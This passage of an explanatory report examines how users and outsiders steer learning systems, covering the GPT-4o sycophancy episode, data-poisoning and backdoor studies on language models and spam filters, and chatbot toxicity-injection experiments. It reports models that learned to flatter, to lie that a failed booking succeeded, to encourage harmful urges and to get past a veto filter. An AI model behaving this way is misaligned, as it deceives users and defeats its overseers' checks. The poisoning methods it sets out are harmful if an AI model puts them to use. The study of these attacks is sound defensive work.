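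The bank's records would now show accurate forecasts, even though the bank caused some of the defaults itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that these predictions are often undesirable. A developer therefore can't rule out a harmful feedback loop by checking that the model fits its latest data.

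In the same example, the bank could reduce its average squared error further by scoring the group at about 83 per cent. About 77 per cent would then default, and a group in which more people default is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) also call this "steering" in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, but they mean a firm moving people, while here the word means people outside the firm moving its system.

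The theory also helps make the correction test more exact. Perdomo and colleagues assume that $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same when someone intervenes on the model, so a corrected model gets the same data that such a model would have got without the intervention. The same notation can describe a steerer, since the theory covers people who adapt strategically, but her contribution to $\mathcal{D}$ depends on her target and on how the system trains. If the developer changes the training method but keeps the released model the same, her contribution changes, while that of the ordinary travellers does not.

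*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, claims that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. If that is even roughly right, most systems that train on their users have some feedback loop, so finding one is not evidence that anyone is steering the system.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

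OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and so had probably amplified the shift.

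This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much the ratings contributed. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy because users' approval helped both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

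OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither post mentions a campaign by users, and the sycophancy can be explained without one, because many people, each rating their own conversation, liked being agreed with.

OpenAI did not report that users changed their ratings after the correction to bring the flattery back. This doesn't settle whether users had been steering the model deliberately, because OpenAI published no figures for ratings before and after, and restoring an earlier model had also removed the update through which their ratings had taken effect.

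### When the model manipulates the users

Training on ratings can also produce a model that manipulates the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had other language models play the users and rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Then they repeatedly applied preference tuning, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

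In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs-down if the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting those urges, so it learned to encourage them. When only 2 per cent of these users would reward bad advice, the model learned to identify that 2 per cent from clues about their character and gave the others appropriate answers.

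The simulated users were not trying to change the model, so none of this was steering. They had fixed rating habits, and training pushed the model toward answers that exploited those habits.

The researchers tried to correct the problem by having another model veto harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this could stop the model from learning to lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training had produced a behaviour that got past the veto, even though users rated conversations the same way as before. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour could easily mistake this for an opponent changing tactics.

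Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, and they conceded that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They list malicious steering among the reasons ratings can mislead, and they think users could train harmful behaviour into a model intentionally or by accident. But their experiments don't show how well a deliberate attempt would work.

### When outsiders know the measure

A person deliberately steering the system can use the developer's training and doesn't have to defeat it. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it for control.

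A measure can fail without an opponent, because choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call the failure adversarial when someone with different goals causes it. In the version closest to steering, an outsider acts first, knowing which measure the developer will later use to select. Their simplest model has two equations:

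$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The developer wants $G_R$ but can only see the measure $M_R$, which also rises with an irrelevant feature $X$. The outsider wants $G_A$ and selects for cases in which $G_A$ and $X$ are both high or both low.

Suppose the developer wants helpful travel advice and picks the answers that users rate highest, but users also give higher ratings to a gushing tone. The candidate answers are all equally helpful and split evenly into four kinds: gushing about Lisbon, gushing about Oslo, plain about Lisbon and plain about Oslo. If the developer picks the top-rated half, all the chosen answers are gushing, and half of them recommend Lisbon, the same share as before.

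Now suppose an outsider can influence the pool, and fills half of it with gushing answers about Lisbon and half with plain answers about Oslo. A developer who counts mentions of each city will find nothing wrong. But the gushing answers are rated higher, so when the developer picks the top-rated answers, they all recommend Lisbon. The outsider has not changed the ratings or the selection rule, and the rearranged pool favors Lisbon only because the developer selects from it.

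In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) extended the idea to systems that learn from a stream of data. In one of his examples, someone attacks a rating system by posting false reviews or by discouraging the most or least satisfied customers from writing any. The second method needs no false statements, so it is hard to catch by checking reviews one at a time.

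*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term "adversarial Goodhart" differently, to mean that the model being trained manipulates the measure. This is closer to what Williams and colleagues found than to anything a user does.

### Which extreme the training reaches

A small push from outsiders can have a large effect if the training already tends towards extremes. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this tendency in systems that search for the highest-scoring way to meet an objective. The best score often lies at an extreme that the designer would hardly recognise as what they wanted. For example, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could fit in the most faces by making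 each one as small as possible.

According to the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Outsiders who control part of the training signal can influence which features become extreme.

Suppose a bot writes 100-word answers that can contain flattery, praise of Lisbon, or both. Users' ratings give it 1 point for each word of flattery and 0.98 for each word about Lisbon, so the highest-scoring answer is 100 words of flattery. If a few outsiders raise the value of Lisbon to 1.01, the highest-scoring answer becomes 100 words about Lisbon. An increase of only 0.03 points per word changes the whole answer because the bot already scored highest by using only one kind of content.

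This depends on how the score rises with the number of words. A small push has a small effect when each extra word adds less than the one before. For example, if people tire of both ingredients, so that the points rise with the square root of the number of words, the best answer has about 49 words on Lisbon before the outsiders' push and 50 or 51 after it.

Some evidence suggests that the people who give the ratings can determine which extreme a real model reaches. In the political setting that Williams and colleagues tested, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme, so the extreme varied with the user even though the objective stayed the same. The switch from lying about bookings to discouraging them also fits a prediction in *Edge instantiation* that forbidding one bad solution tends to produce a similar one.

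Still, edge instantiation is a hypothesis about AI systems much more capable than these, and the article says the problem is much less severe in weaker ones. Real training also moves in small steps from an existing model, and developers can stop it long before it reaches the highest possible score. The word-count example shows the most a small push could do, rather than its usual effect.

### Does the developer still control the objective?

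One could object that outsiders change only the data a system learns from, while the developer still sets its training objective. Manheim similarly distinguishes feeding a system false data from altering its reward function directly, which normally requires access to the computers it runs on.

The objection is right about the formula, but when the formula measures success on users' data, the data determine which weights count as successful. If the travel bot trains on 100 messages for Lisbon and 100 for Oslo, its average loss is lowest when it recommends each city half the time. If outsiders add 200 messages for Lisbon, the loss is lowest when it recommends Lisbon 75 per cent of the time. The developer hasn't changed the formula, but training now moves the bot towards what the outsiders want.

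The developer has more control if part of the objective doesn't depend on users. If it adds 400 messages of its own, evenly divided between the cities, the best value falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent. This resembles the balance OpenAI described, in which a main reward signal limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal.

Adding trusted data works less well if it covers different situations from the ones users influence. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into their training, up to 75 per cent of the total, and found that this did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. The toy bot has only one weight, so every message changes it, but a large model can learn good behaviour from the developer's examples and bad behaviour from users', and show each in different conversations.

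The developer still controls the objective in the sense that it can change the formula, discard data or stop training on users. But as long as it trains on their data, it shares control over the result with whoever supplies it. How much control a small group can get depends on more than its share of the messages.

### Is it only a matter of degree?

Fans and campaigners make it harder to see the line between steering and ordinary feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on how listeners could reorder playlists to win more exposure for underrepresented artists, and how drivers could act together to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms. They treat such action as a way for people with little power to influence a platform that learns from them. An ordinary user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-down, hoping it will use fewer emoji, is also trying to change it in a small way.

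One test for deliberate steering is whether someone would send the same input if they knew that nothing would train on it. A fan who plays a song because she likes it would still play it, but a fan who leaves it on repeat all night with the sound off, so that the platform recommends it to others, would not. The person complaining about emoji might be somewhere in between. By this standard, the listeners and drivers are steering, even if their cause is good.

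Deliberate steering means trying to change what a system learns, not just wanting something from it. A borrower who pays off a credit card just before applying for a loan is trying to influence the bank's current model, and may not care what the next one learns from him. Many of the people who typed "repeat after me" to Tay may have wanted only a screenshot of its reply.

The objection is right that the difference is one of degree, since people's motives are often mixed and whole populations contain both kinds of user. But the difference is still definite, because it is how much of the input depends on its expected effect on training. Suppose 900 of a thousand ratings would have been the same whatever their effect on training, and 100 would not. Those 100 are the ones likely to change when the developer alters how it uses ratings.

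The developer can't tell from a single rating whether a user is steering deliberately, because a sincere thumbs-up and a tactical one change the weights by the same amount. The difference matters when the developer tries to fix the problem. If users merely like flattery, the developer can remove the cause by no longer rewarding it, but users who want a particular result may look for another way to get it.

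## How can a small coordinated group outweigh everyone else?

A few people can outweigh a much larger number by sending their messages close together or by concentrating on a subject that hardly anyone else mentions, even if they supply only a tiny share of everything the system receives. Their success depends mostly on how the system updates and how much of its behaviour they want to change.

### A burst of messages

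Suppose a system keeps one number, $v$, as a running average of how favourable its users' messages are to some idea. It updates the number after each message:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(x - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x$ is the score of the latest message and $\eta$ is again the step size. This is about the simplest form of online learning. The number starts at 0, ordinary users' messages average 0, and a group of attackers always sends messages that score 1.

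If the attackers supply a steady 5 per cent of the messages, the number settles near 0.05. An attacking message raises it by $\eta(1-v)$ and an ordinary one lowers it by $\eta v$ on average, so their effects balance when $0.05(1-v) = 0.95v$, which gives $v = 0.05$. The step size $\eta$ affects how quickly the number gets there and how much it wobbles, but not where it settles.

The attackers can do much better by sending their messages all at once. After $k$ attacking messages in a row, the number has risen from 0 to $1-(1-\eta)^k$. With a burst of 50, the result depends heavily on the step size:

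| Step size | After 50 attacking messages | After 50 more ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

If the system receives a thousand messages that day, the burst is only 5 per cent of them. But at the larger step size, anyone who talks to the system just after the burst gets answers that reflect almost only the attackers' messages.

The larger step size also makes the burst easy to undo, since 50 ordinary messages bring the number back to about 0.07. This recovery helps little if the system posts in public, because people can take screenshots while the number is high. At the smaller step size, the burst barely moves the number, but most of that small change remains 50 messages later.

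A tiny step size would also make the system slow to learn from honest users. If everyone's opinion really changed from 0 to 1, the number would get nine-tenths of the way there in about 45 messages at the larger step size and about 2,300 at the smaller.

### Shifting what a system counts as normal

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the mathematics of such an attack on a common type of security program. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary requests to a web server look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. The kind they studied represents each request as a point in space and accepts it if it lies within a fixed radius of a centre, $c$, which is the average of past requests. When the detector learns online, each request it accepts moves the centre:

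$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\,(x - c_{\text{old}})$$

This is the running average again, with a step size of $1/n$, where $n$ is roughly the number of requests the detector remembers.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the accepted region. She can send harmless requests just inside the edge, on the side nearest the malicious one. The detector accepts each request and shifts its centre by $1/n$ of a radius. The edge shifts too, so her next request can lie slightly further out, and eventually the accepted region covers the malicious request.

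Kloft and Laskov proved that this is the best strategy for her. If she controls all the traffic, $i$ requests move the centre by $i/n$ radii. With $n = 1{,}000$, the centre moves one radius after 1,000 requests and five radii after 5,000. Unlike in the earlier example, her progress never slows down, because her inputs move outwards along with the centre.

A detector that never forgets is much harder to move. In that case $n$ is the number of requests it had learned from before the attack, and the centre moves by at most

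$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii. If $n$ is again 1,000, one radius takes at least 1,718 attacking requests and five take about 147,000, because each request counts for less than the one before. The same is true of honest requests, however, so this detector also adapts more and more slowly when ordinary traffic changes, and adapting is the reason for learning online in the first place.

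The attacker can also do much less if she supplies only part of the traffic, because honest requests keep pulling the centre back. If each request comes from her with probability $\nu$, she can move the centre at most $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii on average, however long she continues. With 5 per cent of the traffic, that limit is about 0.053 radii.

Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on how far the malicious request lay outside the accepted region. They simulated in full one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2 per cent. The attacker succeeded with 16 per cent of the traffic and failed with 14.

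This should reassure the owners of busy websites, since few attackers can supply a twentieth of the traffic. But the limit assumes that $\nu$ is the same for every request. During a burst, the attacker supplies nearly all the requests, so $i/n$ is a better estimate of how far the centre can move. If $n$ is 20, which corresponds to the larger step size in the first example, 50 uninterrupted requests could move the centre by 2.5 radii, compared with 0.05 radii if $n$ is 1,000.

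Kloft and Laskov also assumed that the attacker always knows exactly where the centre is. That is a reasonable worst case for a security program, but an attacker who can see only a system's replies would be less effective.

### A tiny share of everything can be most of one topic

A group can also dominate a narrow topic without sending a burst of messages. For example, if a chatbot receives 96,000 messages in a day and only 200 mention a certain local politician, attackers who write 180 of those supply 0.19 per cent of all the messages but 90 per cent of the messages about the politician.

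Suppose the bot keeps a separate average for each topic, and again scores attackers' messages 1 and everyone else's 0. The average for the politician is 0.9, while the average over all messages is below 0.002. A developer who watches only the overall average will see nothing wrong. The other 95,800 messages won't correct the politician's average, because they are about other topics.

These numbers and those in the running-average example are hypothetical, not measurements of Tay. The total of 96,000 is based only on roughly how many tweets Tay posted.

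A real language model behaves like something between a single average over all topics and a separate average for each one. Training on one topic can change its answers on others, so ordinary messages about other politicians might dilute the attack a little, though probably much less than the overall share of messages would suggest.

### When the theory guarantees success

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) turned the point about topics into a theorem in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They had in mind gig workers who want better treatment from a platform, and they do not regard coordinated action as hostile, but the mathematics applies equally to hostile groups.

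In their model, a firm trains a classifier, $f$, on examples that each consist of some data, $x$, and a label, $y$. For instance, $x$ might be a résumé and $y$ the job it suits. Most people supply ordinary examples, which follow a distribution $P_0$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the population forms a collective, whose members alter their own examples by an agreed rule to produce a different distribution, $P^*$. The firm sees only the mixture:

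$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

The collective wants the classifier to give a label of its choice, $y^*$, to anything that carries a certain mark, such as an unusual piece of formatting. Each member adds the mark to her data, which turns $x$ into $g(x)$, and changes the label to $y^*$. The collective's success, $S(\alpha)$, is the probability that the trained classifier gives the label $y^*$ to an ordinary person's data once someone has added the mark. Hardt and colleagues proved that

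$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\xi$$

The remaining symbols mean the following:

- $\xi$ is an upper limit on how often marked data occur among ordinary examples. A mark that nobody else uses has $\xi = 0$.
- $\Delta$ measures how strongly ordinary examples count against the collective's label. For marked data, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of $y^*$. It is never more than 1, and it is 0 if $y^*$ is already the likeliest label.
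- $\varepsilon$ measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on marked data. A perfect classifier has $\varepsilon = 0$, and the bound applies when $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

In the example of the messages about the politician, the topic is the mark. The attackers' share of messages, $\alpha$, is 180 in 96,000. Of the 95,820 ordinary messages, 20 are on the topic, so $\xi$ is about 0.00021. Multiplying $\xi$ by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ gives 20/180, or about 0.11, which is the number of ordinary messages on the topic for each message from the attackers. If the classifier is perfect and ordinary messages count as strongly as possible against the attackers ($\Delta = 1$), the attackers succeed at least 89 per cent of the time. If the classifier is less accurate, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guaranteed minimum falls to 86 per cent.

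The size of the whole dataset matters only if more data means more ordinary examples with the mark.

The formula also gives the critical mass, the smallest collective that can reach a chosen level of success. If one ordinary example in 10,000 carries the mark, a collective of about one person in 1,000 is enough for 90 per cent success with a perfect classifier. If one ordinary example in 100 carries it, the same success may take about 9 per cent of the population.

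The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a collective may do better. It also assumes that the firm knows the full mixture of data, as if it had unlimited examples. A real system trained on only a handful of marked examples might not learn the mark at all.

### Changing everything is harder

A group can plant a mark without competing with the ordinary data, but this leaves most of the system's behaviour unchanged. To change the model's behaviour as a whole, the group has to outweigh those data.

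Hardt and colleagues worked out how many people this takes when the firm picks the weights with the lowest average loss, and the loss has a single lowest point. Suppose the model already has the weights the collective wants. Ordinary examples then push it away with some average strength, $A$, and the collective's examples push the other way with strength $B$. The model stays where it is if the two cancel, so the collective needs a share of

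$$\alpha = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

In the running-average example, attackers who want to hold the number at 0.5 need half of all messages, because the ordinary messages pull with a strength of 0.5 and theirs push back with the same strength. To hold it at 0.05, they need only 5 per cent, because the ordinary pull is just 0.05 and they can push back with 0.95. In general, a collective can more easily obtain a model that already fits the ordinary data fairly well.

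These results concern a firm that trains once on a fixed dataset. The paper also covers a firm that updates its model step by step and a collective that can see the current model and choose new examples before each step. In Hardt and colleagues' analysis, such a collective can lead even a complicated model to a target it chooses, as long as the model can avoid regions where ordinary data push strongly against the collective. This is the part of their theory closest to an outsider steering a chatbot that learns while people use it, but few outsiders can inspect a company's model between updates.

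### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. Across more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many résumés the collective controlled.

The collective marked its résumés by repeating a rare formatting symbol throughout them. When members could also change their résumés' labels, fewer than 125 people, well under 0.5 per cent of the training data, controlled the model's predictions for marked résumés.

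Real freelancers can edit their résumés but usually can't decide how the platform labels them. So in another version, only people who already had the target label took part, and they changed only the text. Once about a tenth of the people with that label joined (1 to 5 per cent of the dataset, depending on the skill), they could reliably get the model to include the target skill among its predictions, but they couldn't consistently make it the top prediction.

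The theory suggests this is because a mark alone may not be enough to overrule ordinary data that clearly point to another label. To check this, the researchers gave random labels to some of the training résumés, which weakened the competing evidence. The text-only collective then did much better.

The collective also did better when the firm trained its model for longer. This agrees with the formula, in which a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. A model that learns its data more thoroughly also learns the collective's mark better.

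The experiment shows control over résumés that contain the strange symbol, in a model trained once on a fixed dataset. Nobody was trying to detect the collective, and a firm that noticed the symbol could have deleted it from every résumé before training.

### Why people join

A collective has to persuade people to take part, even though each of them could leave the work to others. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), a study of collective action on systems with privacy protections, traces this free-rider problem to the economist Olson's work in the 1960s.

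Hardt and colleagues offer a simple version. Joining costs a person $c$. Members get a benefit equal to the collective's success, $S(\alpha)$, while people who stay out get a fraction of it, $\gamma S(\alpha)$. A self-interested person joins if the difference is worth more than the cost, which means

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders enjoy half the benefit, people will join once success passes 0.4. Until then, a collective needs committed members or somebody willing to pay, but afterward it can grow by itself.

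Users on the message board where people shared the "repeat after me" trick only had to copy one short instruction, which left little room for error. Joining in took little effort, and many of them probably enjoyed it, so an organiser would not have needed to pay anyone.

A group's members may carry out the plan imperfectly, and rival groups may have plans of their own. *Sync or Sink* treats both as one problem, in which the altered data come from several distributions instead of one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) found that the results several groups achieve depend on their sizes and on how closely their aims agree. If 90 of the 180 messages about the politician had praised him and the other 90 had attacked him, the attackers would have gained nothing from their large share of the topic.

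### One email in a hundred

Researchers had shown years before Tay that a small number of messages could ruin a learning system. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free email filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example weekly, on the email it had received, which is continual learning in batches rather than online learning.

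SpamBayes learns which words suggest spam. Before some adjustments for rare words, its score for a word is

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of spam emails that contain the word and $h$ the share of legitimate emails that do. The attackers sent emails stuffed with ordinary English words. The organisation correctly labelled them as spam, and the filter therefore learned that ordinary words were signs of spam.

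In an inbox with 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, a rare word such as "turbine" might appear in 20 of the legitimate emails and none of the spam, giving it a spam score of 0. If 101 attack emails containing the word arrive, its score rises to 0.83. If those emails also contain "meeting", a common word that appears in 2,500 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam emails, its score rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack changes the score of "turbine" much more because so few earlier emails contained it.

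Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a standard collection of real email, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, or 1 per cent of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate email that the researchers judged most users would gain nothing from keeping it.

The figure of 1 per cent understates the attackers' strength, as the researchers acknowledged, because each attack email contained a huge number of words. When attack emails made up 2 per cent of the emails, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages put together, so over 85 per cent of the words the filter learned from came from the attackers.

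The researchers also tried to block a specific email, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words likely to appear in it. They picked 20 target emails and sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30 per cent of a target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets. This attack needs far fewer words because the attacker wants to block only one email.

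### Attempts on Gmail

Spammers have tried something similar outside the laboratory. Bursztein's account of Google's anti-abuse work, *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), reports that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

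This is good evidence that people deliberately steer learning systems for money. It doesn't show how well they succeed, because Bursztein did not say how many accounts took part, how the filter used their reports, or whether any attempt changed what reached inboxes. Gmail also combined several classifiers with other checks, including the sender's reputation, so misleading one classifier might have had little effect.

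His advice shows that he thought the danger was a small group of users or internet addresses supplying a large fraction of the training data. He recommended that developers prevent this, for instance by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. This limit works better against a few people who each send a lot than against a crowd whose members each send a little.

### Broken ransomware on VirusTotal

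VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to check. Other developers use the results to train their own systems, so an uploaded file can influence those systems too.

Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a summary of MITRE's entry on the case, says somebody had submitted many samples within a short time. According to AVID (2023), the samples all had the same compile time, and the researchers found that somebody had used a tool to make mutated versions of an original file. Some of the mutants could not run, but antivirus products still classified them as the same ransomware.

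The catalogues call this data poisoning. *added VirusTotal case-study*, a revision of the catalogue that preceded MITRE's, states that the mutants poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use to identify the family. But none of these accounts shows that the uploads changed what a system had learned. Showing that would require comparing the system's answers before and after it trained on the uploads, which none of the accounts does. An antivirus product may label a broken file as ransomware only because the file resembles ransomware it already detects, and it would have made the same mistake without that training. The accounts also don't identify the uploader or a motive.

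Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that an attacker can add tiny malicious patterns to harmless programs so that antivirus products label the programs as harmful. A malware detector trained on those labels learns the errors. The attacker doesn't need access to the detector's dataset, because the detector's developer collects the wrong labels from a trusted source.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

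*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on language models by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text from the public web, to which anyone can contribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models almost impossible to poison.

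The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more text, as is usual. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each contained a short trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that a model would write normally until it saw the phrase and then produce nonsense.

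The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 on their scale as a success, and all the models with 250 documents went above 200.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect them.

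The theory of collective action helps explain this. No ordinary document contains the trigger, so no clean text conflicts with what the attackers teach the model to produce after it. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, $\xi$ is therefore 0, and a collective of any size is certain to succeed. The formula leaves out that a real model needs enough examples to learn the connection, as the failure with 100 documents shows. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poisoned text. They also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the additional clean text they are trained on.

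They found the same pattern with other target behaviors. One backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that developers use to adapt a finished model. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

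All of this concerns one-off training, in which a developer collects a dataset, trains on it and stops. But one experiment also bears on systems that keep learning. After poisoning the model that switched languages, the researchers trained it further on clean text only. The backdoor weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule. It faded more slowly than the effect of a burst on the running average, probably because clean text without the trigger did little to change how the model responded to it.

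A backdoor that produces gibberish is also a much smaller change than what people believe happened to Tay. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model racist in ordinary conversation, where it has trained on a vast amount of contrary text. The attackers could also write whole documents, whereas a chatbot user may be able to contribute only messages or ratings.

### Does more data protect a system?

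More data makes a system's overall behaviour harder to change. If attackers must send 5 per cent of the messages to hold the average at 0.05, they need 50 messages in a thousand but 50,000 in a million.

It does much less against people who want to change something specific. Suppose the chatbot with the 200 messages about a politician becomes ten times as popular, and ordinary users send 200 messages about him instead of 20. The attackers' 180 messages fall from 90 to 47 per cent of the messages about him. But the attackers can move to a subject nobody else discusses, where the extra users make no difference. The results with triggers are the extreme case, since an attacker can invent a phrase that no honest person will ever write.

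*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. The researchers derived this from a mathematical model and checked it on artificial data. It doesn't prove that big companies are easier targets, but it is a reason not to rely on size for protection.

Larger models don't seem to be safer either, at least up to the 13 billion weights that Souly and colleagues tested. 250 documents might not work on a much bigger model, but they found no sign that the number needed rises with size.

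For a system that learns online, the amount of past data matters only if the system gives it weight. Suppose the system's estimate starts at 0 and a group sends 50 messages with a value of 1. If the system averages these equally with a million old messages with a value of 0, the estimate rises to about 0.00005. If it uses a fixed step size of 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.92, whether it has learned from a million earlier messages or none.

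## Can ordinary users retrain a modern language model through chat and ratings?

Users can retrain a language model this way in laboratory experiments. Researchers have made small chatbots abusive by retraining them on hostile conversations, and have shifted the answers of larger models using only prompts and votes. Votes worked well for changing which of two answers a model chose, but poorly for making it state a new falsehood unprompted. Nobody has published a comparable test on a commercial product, although at least one company now retrains its models on users' behaviour several times a day.

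### A laboratory version of Tay

In the popular account of Tay, hostile users talked to the chatbot until it became hostile to everyone. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this can happen to a chatbot whose developer periodically retrains it on recent conversations.

The researchers used two chatbots, both tiny by current standards. They built the first, DD-BART, which has 140 million weights, by training a general language model on about 13,000 everyday English conversations. The second was a 400-million-weight version of Facebook's BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show traits such as empathy. Other chatbots played the friendly users, and an automated abuser joined some of the conversations and was abusive in every message it sent.

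The retraining used only the users' side of each conversation, as examples of how to reply. Developers do this to stop a bot from learning its own mistakes, but it gives a hostile user a lot of influence over what the bot learns. If the bot remarks on the weather and the user responds with an insult, the bot trains on that insult as a good reply to such a remark.

The table shows the percentage of toxic replies after retraining, when the abuser was a chatbot trained to write insults that fitted the conversation.

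| Share of conversations that were hostile | DD-BART, ordinary message | BlenderBot, ordinary message | DD-BART, abusive message | BlenderBot, abusive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 9.58 | 4.64 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 2.66 | 37.80 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 7.60 | 60.52 | 40.06 |

The insults had to fit the conversation to have much effect. When the abuser picked them at random from a collection of abusive tweets, DD-BART gave toxic replies to only 1.5 per cent of ordinary messages, even when 30 per cent of the conversations were hostile. BlenderBot was harder to corrupt in this way, the researchers suspect because it was trained on empathetic conversation.

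The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers tuned their toxicity detector to avoid false alarms, and in testing it caught only about two-thirds of toxic text. It might also miss a bot's polite agreement with a racist message. *Optimus* (2025), a later study of toxic training data, treats such agreement as a separate class of toxicity.

If Tay did learn in this way, the people baiting it would have seen it become abusive long before anyone else did. When 1 per cent of conversations were hostile, DD-BART answered abuse with abuse about one time in ten, but was abusive to ordinary users only about once in 800 replies. For it to be abusive in a fifth of its replies to ordinary messages, 30 per cent of conversations had to be hostile. For a bot that received one message for each of Tay's 96,000 tweets, that would be about 29,000 hostile messages. A bot that updated after every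 few messages might need fewer, since a burst of hostile messages could change its behaviour for a while, but the researchers tested only retraining in one large batch.

The researchers also tried to make the bots abusive only when a certain word appeared. When 30 per cent of the training conversations were hostile, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 90 per cent of messages containing the word and 3 per cent of other ordinary messages. BlenderBot hardly responded to the word after training on varied abuse, but after training on repetitive abuse it gave toxic replies to the word over 99 per cent of the time. Repetitive abuse is easier for a developer to spot, however.

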